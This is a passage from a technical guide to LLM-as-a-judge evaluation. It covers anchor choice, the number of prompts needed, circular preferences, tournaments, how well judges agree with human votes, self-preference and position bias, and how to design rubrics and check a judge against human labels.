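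Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $M$ is the number of models, and $v_{i,a}$ is the verdict on model $a$'s reply to prompt $i$. Informativeness was 45% for o3, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61% for o3-mini, the highest of all. More informative anchors tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking.

An anchor of middling quality separates the most pairs of models. Suppose the judge gives only wins and losses, and a share $p$ of the models beats the anchor on some prompt. The prompt separates two models if one wins and the other loses, which happens for about $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs. That share is 50% when half the models win, but 18% when one in ten does.

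The published figures go above 50% because the judges used a five-step scale, on which a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. A plain win rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so an evaluator who reports one should expect a lower informative share than these figures suggest.

Informativeness determines how many prompts a test needs. Suppose that on informative prompts, model A does better than model B 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this edge with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative prompts must be

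$$n = \left( \frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05} \right)^2 \approx 617$$

If 61% of prompts are informative, the test needs 1,012 prompts to get 617 informative ones. With o3 as the anchor, 45% are informative, so it needs 1,372. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750, which is too few in both cases. A two-sided test is safer when nobody knows in advance which model is better, but it needs about 783 informative prompts, or 1,284 in total at 61%.

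To relate this to win rates, suppose again that there are only wins and losses and that half the prompts are informative. Model A then does better on 27.5% of all prompts and worse on 22.5%, so the two models' win rates differ by 5 points, for example 52% and 47%. Detecting that difference takes 1,234 prompts.

Larger differences can be detected with far fewer prompts. If 61% of verdicts are informative, detecting a 60–40 edge takes 251 prompts, a 65–35 edge takes 110, and a 70–30 edge takes 61. At that rate and with one verdict per question, MT-Bench's 80 questions could be enough to detect a 70–30 edge but not a 65–35 one. This is a serious limit for multi-turn tests, which tend to be small.

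A test that takes the size of each difference into account can recover some of the lost information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated one, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. At the average informativeness of 54%, it needed 930 prompts to detect the small edge, compared with 1,143 for the simple test.

An evaluator can also test an anchor on a small sample before the full run. With 10 prompts and three or more models, the estimated informativeness of the 22 anchors correlated at 0.86 or higher with the full results, and the worst anchors reliably ranked near the bottom.

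### Circular preferences

Ranking models by their results against an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should beat B. Judges sometimes break this rule. Suppose a judge prefers A's reply to B's because it is more accurate, B's to C's because it is friendlier, and C's to A's because it is more detailed. With B as the anchor, A wins and C loses, so A ranks first. With A as the anchor, C ranks first, and with C as the anchor, B does. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that there may be no overall ranking that fits such verdicts.

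Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often verdicts are non-transitive on AlpacaEval. They chose four sets of three models, some well separated and some closely matched, and judged every pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate for three closely matched models. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, was between 20.9% and 22.9% on all four sets.

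Most of these cases involved ties rather than circles like the one above. The researchers counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted a violation if A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. That pattern isn't necessarily irrational, since two differences each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the tie rule, the rates fall to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and between 0.2% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the large gap between the judges disappears. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts depended heavily on order, came out near 50% once they averaged the two orders, and that its other fixed biases then decided the result consistently.

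Some newer judges produce more true circles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that intransitive preferences are common, especially among weaker judges.

Group size, like ties, makes rates from different papers hard to compare. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines its rate as the share of groups of $k$ replies that contain a violation, so the rate depends on $k$. A group of five replies contains ten sets of three. If each set had a 5% chance of being inconsistent, independently of the others, about 40% of groups of five would contain at least one inconsistent set.

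Averaging over hundreds of prompts, as a win rate does, removes most circles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall results when they ranked 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. One appeared when they used a single verdict per pair with the replies in random order. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%.

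The rankings still changed with the anchor. Only 4 of the 20 models kept the same position with every anchor, and any two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of models on average. The paper attributes this to non-transitivity. But several models had nearly equal win rates, and sampling error alone would make them swap places. Saturation would add to the effect when the anchor is very strong or very weak. The result is a good reason not to trust small differences in rank, but it doesn't show how much of the instability comes from circular preferences.

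### Comparing every pair

A round-robin tournament needs no anchor. It compares every model with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. Xu and colleagues found that this improved agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With length-controlled scores, Kendall's tau rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and the rank correlation from 0.95 to 0.96. Among 190 pairs of models, the tournament put 13 in the opposite order from the human voters, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's usual ranking. Controlling for length had a much larger effect, reducing the number from 35 to 17 without a tournament, so an evaluator with limited time should deal with length bias first.

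The tournament also requires many more comparisons than a single anchor does. Ranking 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions takes about 153,000 comparisons when every pair is compared, versus about 15,000 when one of the models is the anchor, not counting repeats with the response order swapped.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version that needs fewer comparisons, based on the Swiss system used in chess. The evaluator first compares a new model with a random one from the existing ranking. It estimates the new model's strength from the result, compares it with the model closest in strength that it hasn't yet faced, and repeats. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Ranking 20 models takes 65 pairings (about 52,000 comparisons) instead of 190, and the agreement with people was nearly the same as for the full tournament.

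Tournaments can use live conversations too. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), two models debate each other over several rounds, and a committee of five models picks the winner. The main experiment, with nine models, cost about $45.

Another way to avoid depending on one anchor is to compare the new model with many existing models. Lushtaku and colleagues take stored replies from Chatbot Arena, have a judge compare the new model's replies with a random sample of them, and calculate an Elo rating. In a check on 20 models, ratings based on a judge's verdicts differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points, enough to turn an even match into a predicted 58–42 split.

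It is less clear whether a fixed budget should go on more prompts or more pairings. Gao and colleagues held the number of verdicts constant and got better rankings from more prompts with fewer comparisons on each. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the average agreement between their all-pairs ranking and the human one hardly changed between 50 and 750 prompts, although it varied more with few prompts. Comparing every pair of the 22 models on 50 prompts takes 11,550 verdicts, fewer than the 15,750 needed to compare the models with one anchor on 750 prompts. When prompts are cheap, using many is probably better, since they also cover more topics. When the prompts are long conversations that take hours of paid work to collect, comparing every pair gets more information from each one.

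Comparing two or three models doesn't require an outside anchor. Three models form three pairs, so comparing them directly takes the same number of verdicts as comparing each with an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise against an outside anchor when there is an obvious opponent, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on.

### Saturation over a long conversation

A score is saturated when the reference nearly always wins or nearly always loses. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight fairly small models on both versions of Arena-Hard with the same judge. Against the first version's reference, an early GPT-4, Tiny Aya, Apertus-8B and EuroLLM-9B won 20%, 13% and 7% of their comparisons, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Against the second version's stronger references, they won 2%, 2% and 1%, and these scores were too close to distinguish the models.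 The prompts also changed between versions, so the stronger references may not account for the whole drop.

Saturation is especially misleading when an evaluator tracks one model through a conversation. Suppose that a model's Bradley–Terry strength halves between the first round and the twentieth. How far its win rate falls depends on where it started:

| Win rate in round 1 | Win rate in round 20 | Change |
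|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | −2.4 points |

With 100 test questions, the same loss of quality means about 17 fewer wins in the middle row but only two or three fewer in the bottom one, and a drop that small is easy to mistake for noise. A flat line near 0% or 100% is therefore poor evidence that a model maintains its quality over a long conversation. For the same reason, a model that falls from 50% to 40% has not necessarily declined more than one that falls from 95% to 90%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the first lost about a third of its strength and the second about half.

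The reference can also change during the conversation. If an anchor writes a new reply in each round with the same growing history, it may get worse along with the tested model, and the win rate will stay near 50% while both decline. A reference written once, without the history, stays constant, but a judge may mark it down for ignoring what the user said earlier, which makes the tested model look better in later rounds. Test questions that don't depend on the history avoid this problem, but they don't test whether the model uses what it has been told.

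A pilot for a long-dialogue test should include late rounds as well as early ones, because an anchor that wins about half of its comparisons in the first round may win almost all of them by the fiftieth.

### What to report about a reference

The report should state which model or person wrote the reference responses and whether the responses are available for reuse. For a model, it should give the exact version and sampling settings, since a name like "GPT-4" covers several versions. For multi-turn tests, it should also state what conversation history that model or person saw and whether the reference stayed the same in every round.

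Reports should list wins, ties and losses separately, and for each round if the test has several, so that readers can see whether the score is close to its floor or ceiling. For a ranking of several models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend also publishing the anchor's informativeness. If two models are close and their order matters, a direct comparison between them is the most useful addition.

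## Choosing a judge and writing its instructions

Much of the early trust in language models as judges came from one 2023 result. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. The paper's abstract reports "over 80%" agreement without specifying which comparisons the figure counts.

When GPT-4 and the expert both picked a winner between two first-round replies, they agreed 85% of the time. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Leaving out ties removed 484 of the 1,343 votes. With those votes included, agreement was 66%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4 covered 70% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement in the first case and about half of it in the second.

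The six models compared also differed widely in ability, from LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant, to GPT-4 itself. Agreement was about 70% for the most closely matched pairs of models and nearly 100% for the most lopsided. An evaluator who compares two versions of the same model should expect agreement near 70%.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five newer judges from three companies on 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote. The replies came from nine 2025 models, which formed 33 pairs. Each judge read every battle twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time. A model won only if the judge picked it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

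The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that the typical judge would agree poorly with individual votes but would rank the models much as the voters did, with a Kendall's tau above 0.8. Agreement with individual votes was poor, as expected, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was 0.67, below the predicted 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Ties | Tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
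|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 14.9% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 17.5% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13.3% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 11.6% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22.1% | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas make the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because the sample excluded battles that the user had called a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. A judge that tied 15% of battles and matched the voter on all the others would have a kappa of only about 0.74. Assuming votes and verdicts split evenly between the left and right reply, Flash-Lite matched the voter about 70% of the time when it picked a winner, and Luna about 54%. GPT-4's equivalent figure on Arena votes in 2023 was 87%. Judges have probably not got worse since then, but the comparisons are harder because the nine models were much closer in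 quality than the models of 2023.

The two largest judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than the cheap Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. Luna's poor result may be due to running with its reasoning turned off.

Evaluators who have no human votes often repeat a test with a judge from another company and trust any result that both judges support. Han and Kim checked this practice on the 23 pairs of models where voters had a statistically clear favourite, using one cheap judge from each of three companies. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so combining them gained nothing. Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on 7. When Han and Kim also required Haiku or Flash-Lite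 to agree with Luna, 7 of the 8 remaining results were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result.

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, and all the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Frequent disagreement between two judges therefore suggests that at least one is unsuitable. Agreement is less informative, because without human votes an evaluator can't tell whether the judges are right or share a bias.

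Collecting more verdicts from a poor judge did not help much. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to reliably find the voters' favourite in 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus in 8 and Sonnet in 6. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found it in 22 pairs with 25 verdicts each. Human voting needed 50 or more votes on eight of those pairs.

These results come from single-round battles, so they don't show how judges handle a long dialogue history. With only nine models, reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.06. Each battle also has only one vote. When all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have chosen a reply that most people would consider worse.

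*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), a September analysis by the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, found that judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

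### Why verdicts and rankings can disagree

A judge can be wrong about many single comparisons and still rank models correctly, provided that its errors are random. Suppose people prefer a model's reply to the reference in a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge matches people with probability $a$, whichever side is better. Its win rate for the model is then

$$w_{\text{judge}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w) = 0.5 + (2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

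If $a$ is 0.7, win rates of 55% and 50% become 52% and 50%. The order is still right, but the gap is two fifths as large, so detecting it takes about six times as many comparisons.

Now suppose another judge matches people on all 100 comparisons for the first model, but wrongly gives the second model 10 wins in its 100 comparisons because it is biased toward that model's bulleted lists. This judge agrees with people on 95% of all comparisons, but it ranks the models in the wrong order. Its win rates are 55% for the first model and 60% for the second, while the win rates from people are 55% and 50%.

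Han and Kim found large systematic preferences of this kind. Compared with the voters, Luna scored Anthropic's models about 25 points higher, and all five judges scored Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower. The rank correlations alone could not have shown this, because each judge's tau was within the range that purely random errors would produce with nine models.

The success of Haiku and Flash-Lite may also be partly luck. Both scored Google's and OpenAI's models higher than the voters did, and Anthropic's lower. The voters had Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's three models in the bottom three, so these preferences mostly exaggerated the voters' existing order. The same pattern would appear if the two judges followed majority taste more consistently than individual voters do. A test on models that voters ranked differently would help separate the two explanations.

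Training a judge on relevant human votes can make its rankings very accurate. Arena's automatic scoring system, AutoEval, uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes to give each reply a numerical score. Arena reports that this model predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later human ranking. But AutoEval was tested on the same kind of votes it was trained on, so the result is a poor guide to how well a general-purpose judge will do on a different task.

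### Testing judges on whole conversations

Arena votes measure which reply people like, so they don't show whether a judge would notice that an assistant contradicted itself four rounds later. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ability. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same source, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has no clear flaw, and the other has a flaw planted in exactly one round.

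The seven types of flaw include the assistant forgetting an instruction from early in the conversation and answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, names the round with the flaw and identifies the flaw's type. In a five-round conversation, random guessing would get all three right once in 70 attempts on average.

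GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. Both conversations give the assistant a chance to make the mistake. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the good conversation also asks something that the source doesn't cover, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. Automatic checks, a human audit and the removal of uninformative or very hard pairs reduced 1,200 pairs to 652.

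Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 21 judges, with an Elo rating of 1959, and gpt-oss-20b ranked last, with 762. Gemma 4 31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 1695 at less than a tenth of Gemini's cost. These ratings imply that on a pair where Gemini has an even chance of getting full credit, Gemma has about an 18% chance. The two differ much less on easy pairs. Judges caught invented answers and needless refusals most easily. They had the most trouble catching a failure to ask for clarification, followed by a disorganised answer whose facts were all correct.

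Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two best judges in Han and Kim's study, ranked twelfth here. The two tests compared different sets of judges on different tasks, but the contrast is still a good reason not to choose a judge by one leaderboard. A judge that predicts what voters like may be mediocre at finding mistakes in a long conversation.

The model that wrote the conversations had an advantage as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a second set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.91), although the second ranking used only 107 pairs. Ordinary self-preference does not explain the advantage, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. Perhaps a model more easily recognises a flaw it planted itself. An evaluator who creates test cases with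 a language model should use a different model as the judge.

The scoring rule is much stricter than a win rate, which only requires the judge to pick the better conversation. Dropping the flaw type from the rule hardly changed the ranking of judges, but they still had to name the right round, so the ranking doesn't show how often each one picks the better conversation.

After Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, Tang and colleagues also tried to improve it by changing its prompt. They studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts, which added hints about the flaw types, an explicit comparison of the candidates, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason, and it wrote an average of 549 tokens per comparison, against 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers recommend switching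 judges instead of adjusting prompts.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and there is evidence against it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges, mostly with single replies. The most effective raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance. The two results are compatible, because better instructions can make a judge pay less attention to formatting but may not help it find a contradiction between distant rounds.

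### When the judge is related to a contestant

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own replies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that this was too little evidence to tell whether the bias was real.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure partly because a good model may be right to prefer its own replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, note that a judge's raw scores for its own work mix bias with real quality, and they use independent "gold" judgments to separate the two. If a judge picks its own replies 65% of the time and people pick the same replies 60% of the time, the bias is 5 points, even though the judge's win rate for its own replies is 15 points above 50%.

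Han and Kim used human votes for this purpose. They measured how much more each judge favoured its own company's models than the voters did, then subtracted the same measure for other companies' models. The difference was 19 points for Flash-Lite, 17 for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. The voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. But Haiku marked Anthropic's models down, with a difference of −14 points, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's. Choosing a judge from a different company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Luna's 25-point preference for Anthropic's models shows that an outside judge can be badly biased too.

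A judge may also favour "student" models trained on data from that judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found this bias and reported that it is harder to detect than other biases. Before choosing a judge, it therefore helps to find out which models generated the tested model's training data.

Disguising who wrote each reply only partly reduces a judge's preference for its own. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this self-preference in pairwise comparisons, but it returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. Rewriting replies also changes what the judge evaluates, so it is better used as a check for bias than as a routine step.

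Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, but favoured their own character or model family only slightly. A judge's character can therefore affect its scores even when the judge is unrelated to the contestants.

Self-preference matters less when a model is compared with itself under two conditions, because the same model wrote both replies. It could still matter if one condition changes the model's usual style so much that the judge recognises only the other reply.

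### Panels and trained evaluators

Some evaluators use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, at five times the cost of a single judge.

Actual panels fall between these cases. The majority of Han and Kim's five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, below the 0.89 of the best single judges. They also cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which the best single judge matched or beat the panel because the members' errors were strongly correlated. A standard formula shows how fast correlation reduces the value of extra judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

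$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two.

A panel is still a reasonable choice for an evaluator who has no human labels to identify the best judge. The panel's majority vote did much better than Luna, which had a tau of 0.17. Once human labels show which judge is best for a task, using that judge alone is cheaper and may be more accurate.

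Another way to reduce the cost is to train a small model on the panel's verdicts. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, did this with a system called MTDEval. Five large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, compared about 11,000 pairs of Chinese multi-turn dialogues. The researchers then used the verdicts to train a small scoring component on top of an 8-billion-parameter model, which they left unchanged. The system gives each dialogue a score $f$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that dialogue B is better than dialogue A:

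$$P(B \text{ better}) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(B) - f(A)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the assumed uncertainty in each score.

The training also estimates how reliable each judge is, so that better judges count for more. Suppose one judge that is right 90% of the time prefers B, while two judges that are each right 60% of the time prefer A. A majority vote would choose A. But if the judges' errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, B has an 80% chance of being better, because 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 is four times 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6. The method also assumes independent errors, so biases that all five judges share will pass into the trained model.

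MTDEval agreed with human votes on MT-Bench 91.9% of the time, excluding ties, which matched the best of the large judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, agreed 72.8% of the time. On another set of dialogues, xDial-IEval, MTDEval scored 86.1% and the best large judge scored 90.1%. The large judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison is somewhat old. MTDEval takes little compute to run, but it can only score overall quality and the ten specific qualities it was trained on, such as accuracy and creativity, while a general-purpose judge can follow a new rubric immediately.

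### What to put in the prompt

RankJudge gives further evidence for asking the judge to compare two conversations directly instead of scoring each one separately. Tang and colleagues had the 21 judges score each conversation in 100 pairs from 1 to 10, then ranked the judges again. The new ranking agreed only partly with the pairwise one (Kendall's tau 0.66). The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored good conversations more than 4 points above flawed ones on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. Separate scores are still a useful supplement because they show whether both conversations were good or both were bad.

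A judge comparing multi-turn conversations should receive both in full in a single prompt. Zheng and colleagues first tried a separate prompt for each turn, but GPT-4 sometimes had trouble locating the assistant's previous reply. Putting both full conversations in one prompt largely solved the problem. They also told the judge to focus on the second question. An evaluator who wants a verdict on the whole conversation should leave that instruction out.

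If a question has a known answer, the judge's prompt should include it. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem first reduced the number to 6, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced the number to 3. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the same approach should help with facts a judge can't look up, such as a company's refund policy.

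Han and Kim's prompt is a reasonable starting point. The judge answers the question "Which response better serves the user's request?", may justify its choice in up to three sentences, and must give A, B or tie on the last line. In a trial run, a 300-token limit cut off some of the judges' answers, so the researchers raised the limit and repeated the run. Problems like this are easy to miss if the software silently drops answers that lack a verdict.

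The prompt should also specify whether formatting counts. Soumik found that judges' preference for one style of presentation, usually Markdown over plain prose, was much stronger than position bias. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o often changed its choice when an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list. An evaluator can test a judge for this bias by reformatting a few dozen replies without changing their content and counting how many verdicts change.

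### How the rubric changes the result

A rubric defines what "better" means, so changing it changes what the win rate measures. Suppose a model is playing an 18th-century ship's surgeon, and the user mentions having just burned a hand on a pan. The tested model's reply is to hold the hand under cool running water for 20 minutes. The reference reply, in a convincing sailor's voice, is to rub butter on the burn and wrap it in sailcloth. The tested model wins if the rubric says to prefer accuracy, but loses if it says to prefer character.

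The effect on a score can be large. For example, a model might be tested in 100 such comparisons. In 60 of them, the winner is the same under both rubrics, and the tested model wins 30. In the other 40, its reply is more accurate but less in character. Its win rate is then 70% under the accuracy rubric and 30% under the character rubric, for the same replies. If the judge is told only to pick the "better" reply, how the two qualities are weighted depends on the judge and may differ from one judge to another.

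The simplest solution is to ask the judge about each quality separately and report two win rates. If the evaluator needs a single verdict, the rubric should say which quality takes priority, for example by preferring the more convincing character unless its advice could cause harm. It should also say what to do when both replies are equally good. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their score combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number.

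### Checking the judge against people

Published agreement figures cannot replace checking the judge on the evaluator's own task. About 100 human-labelled comparisons per task is a sensible minimum. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time.

| Human-labelled comparisons per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
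| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

The evaluator should draw the comparisons to label at random from those the judge will decide. A long-dialogue test should sample separately from early, middle and late rounds, since a judge may be reliable in the first round and miss contradictions in the twentieth. Comparisons from the same conversation are not fully independent, so it is better to label one from each of many conversations. Close calls should stay in the sample because removing them would inflate agreement, as it did in the 85% figure from MT-Bench.

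Human labelers should see the same dialogue history and rubric as the judge, with the models' names hidden and the replies in random order. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict before choosing. People who disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases when Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. At least two people should label each comparison independently, because a judge is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree with one another. The evaluator should keep these labels separate from any used to improve the prompt. Han and Kim set aside 1,000 battles for trial runs and finalized the prompt before collecting verdicts on the other 4,000.

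For each task, the evaluator should report the judge's agreement with human labellers (with and without ties), kappa, and the labellers' agreement with each other. An average across tasks can hide a serious weakness. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of coding comparisons and 60% of roleplay comparisons averages 75%.

Evaluators should report the human and judge win rates on the same sample side by side. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 25 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If 13 of those errors favour the tested model and 12 favour the reference, the judge's win rate is only 1 point too high. If 20 favour the tested model and 5 favour the reference, it is 15 points too high. Agreement is 75% in both cases, but in the second the evaluator should change the judge or correct the win rate for the judge's errors.

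## Measuring and cancelling position bias

An evaluator can check a judge for position bias without human labels by showing it the same two replies twice and swapping their order the second time. A judge that judges only by content will pick the same reply both times, which means picking slot A once and slot B once. If it picks slot A both times, something other than content decided at least one verdict.

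### Separating preference from position

An order swap also shows how strong the bias is. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, calculate it from verdicts on a five-step scale, which runs from +2 when the reply in slot A is much better to −2 when the reply in slot B is. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for the tested model's reply, and $b$ its preference for slot A, whatever that slot contains. The tested model's reply sits in slot A in the forward run and in slot B in the reverse run. Moving the reply changes the sign of $q$ but not of $b$:

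$$\text{forward} = q + b \qquad\qquad \text{reverse} = -q + b$$

Subtracting or adding the two verdicts separates the two quantities:

$$q = \frac{\text{forward} - \text{reverse}}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{\text{forward} + \text{reverse}}{2}$$

Suppose the judge gives +2 in the forward run and 0 in the reverse run. Then $q$ is 1 and $b$ is 1, so the judge slightly prefers the tested model's reply, and slot A shifts the score one step toward whichever reply is in it. The forward run alone would have looked like a clear win for the tested model, and the reverse run alone like a tie.

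The formulas are less accurate near the ends of the scale. If $q$ is really 2 and $b$ is 1, the forward verdict should be 3, but the judge can give at most 2, so the formulas return 1.5 for $q$ and 0.5 for $b$. Verdicts on a single pair also vary randomly, so $b$ is worth reporting only as an average over many pairs.

Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 replies against fixed opponents in both orders. The average $b$ was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured slot B, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which gave slot A almost a full step. They also had the judges compare replies with exact copies of themselves, where any verdict except a tie must come from position. Nemotron declared a tie in only 42.3% of these comparisons, DeepSeek in 95.8% and Qwen in 99.6%, although DeepSeek and Qwen clearly favoured slot B when the replies differed. Testing with identical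 replies can therefore reveal a badly biased judge, but passing the test doesn't show that a judge is unbiased.

### Fixed, random and swapped orders

Suppose a judge picks slot A regardless of content on 30% of pairs, and the tested model wins 70% of the rest. Out of 100 pairs, the model wins 49 on content. It also wins the other 30 if it is always in slot A, and loses them if it is always in slot B.

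| Where the tested model's reply appears | Wins from the 30 pairs decided by position | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always in slot A | 30 | 79% |
| Always in slot B | 0 | 49% |
| Random slot for each pair | about 15 | about 64% |
| Both slots, with the two verdicts averaged | 15 | 64% |

Randomising removes the direction of the bias, so neither side gains from its slot. But it still pulls the score towards 50%. If position decides a share $s$ of the pairs and the model wins a share $w$ of the others, the expected score is

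$$0.5 + (1 - s)(w - 0.5)$$

A model that wins 30% of the pairs decided on content would score 36% with the same judge. Position bias therefore makes strong models look weaker and weak models look stronger, even when the order is balanced.

The score of 64% is correct if the two replies in each of the 30 pairs are equally good, since each pair then deserves half credit. In that case, 70% would overstate the model's lead. If the judge missed real differences, the score should be different, and only human labels on those pairs can show by how much.

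Swapping gives the same expected score as randomising but varies less, because every pair decided by position counts as exactly half a win. With 100 pairs, the standard error in this example is 3.9 points with swapping and 4.8 with random order. Swapping also shows that 30% of the verdicts are inconsistent, which can't be detected when each pair is judged in only one order.

However, swapping takes 200 verdicts for those 100 pairs. Using 200 different questions, with the responses in random order, would take the same number of verdicts and bring the standard error down to 3.4 points. For the same number of verdicts, swapping is more precise only if the inconsistent share exceeds $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. Here that threshold is 46%. When questions are easy to produce, it is better to use more of them with the responses in random order, and swap only a sample to measure the bias.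 *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, swapped a random 10% of its comparisons, and both the people and the model judge gave the same verdict after the swap more than 90% of the time. When each test item is a long conversation, new items are harder to produce, so swapping every item makes more sense.

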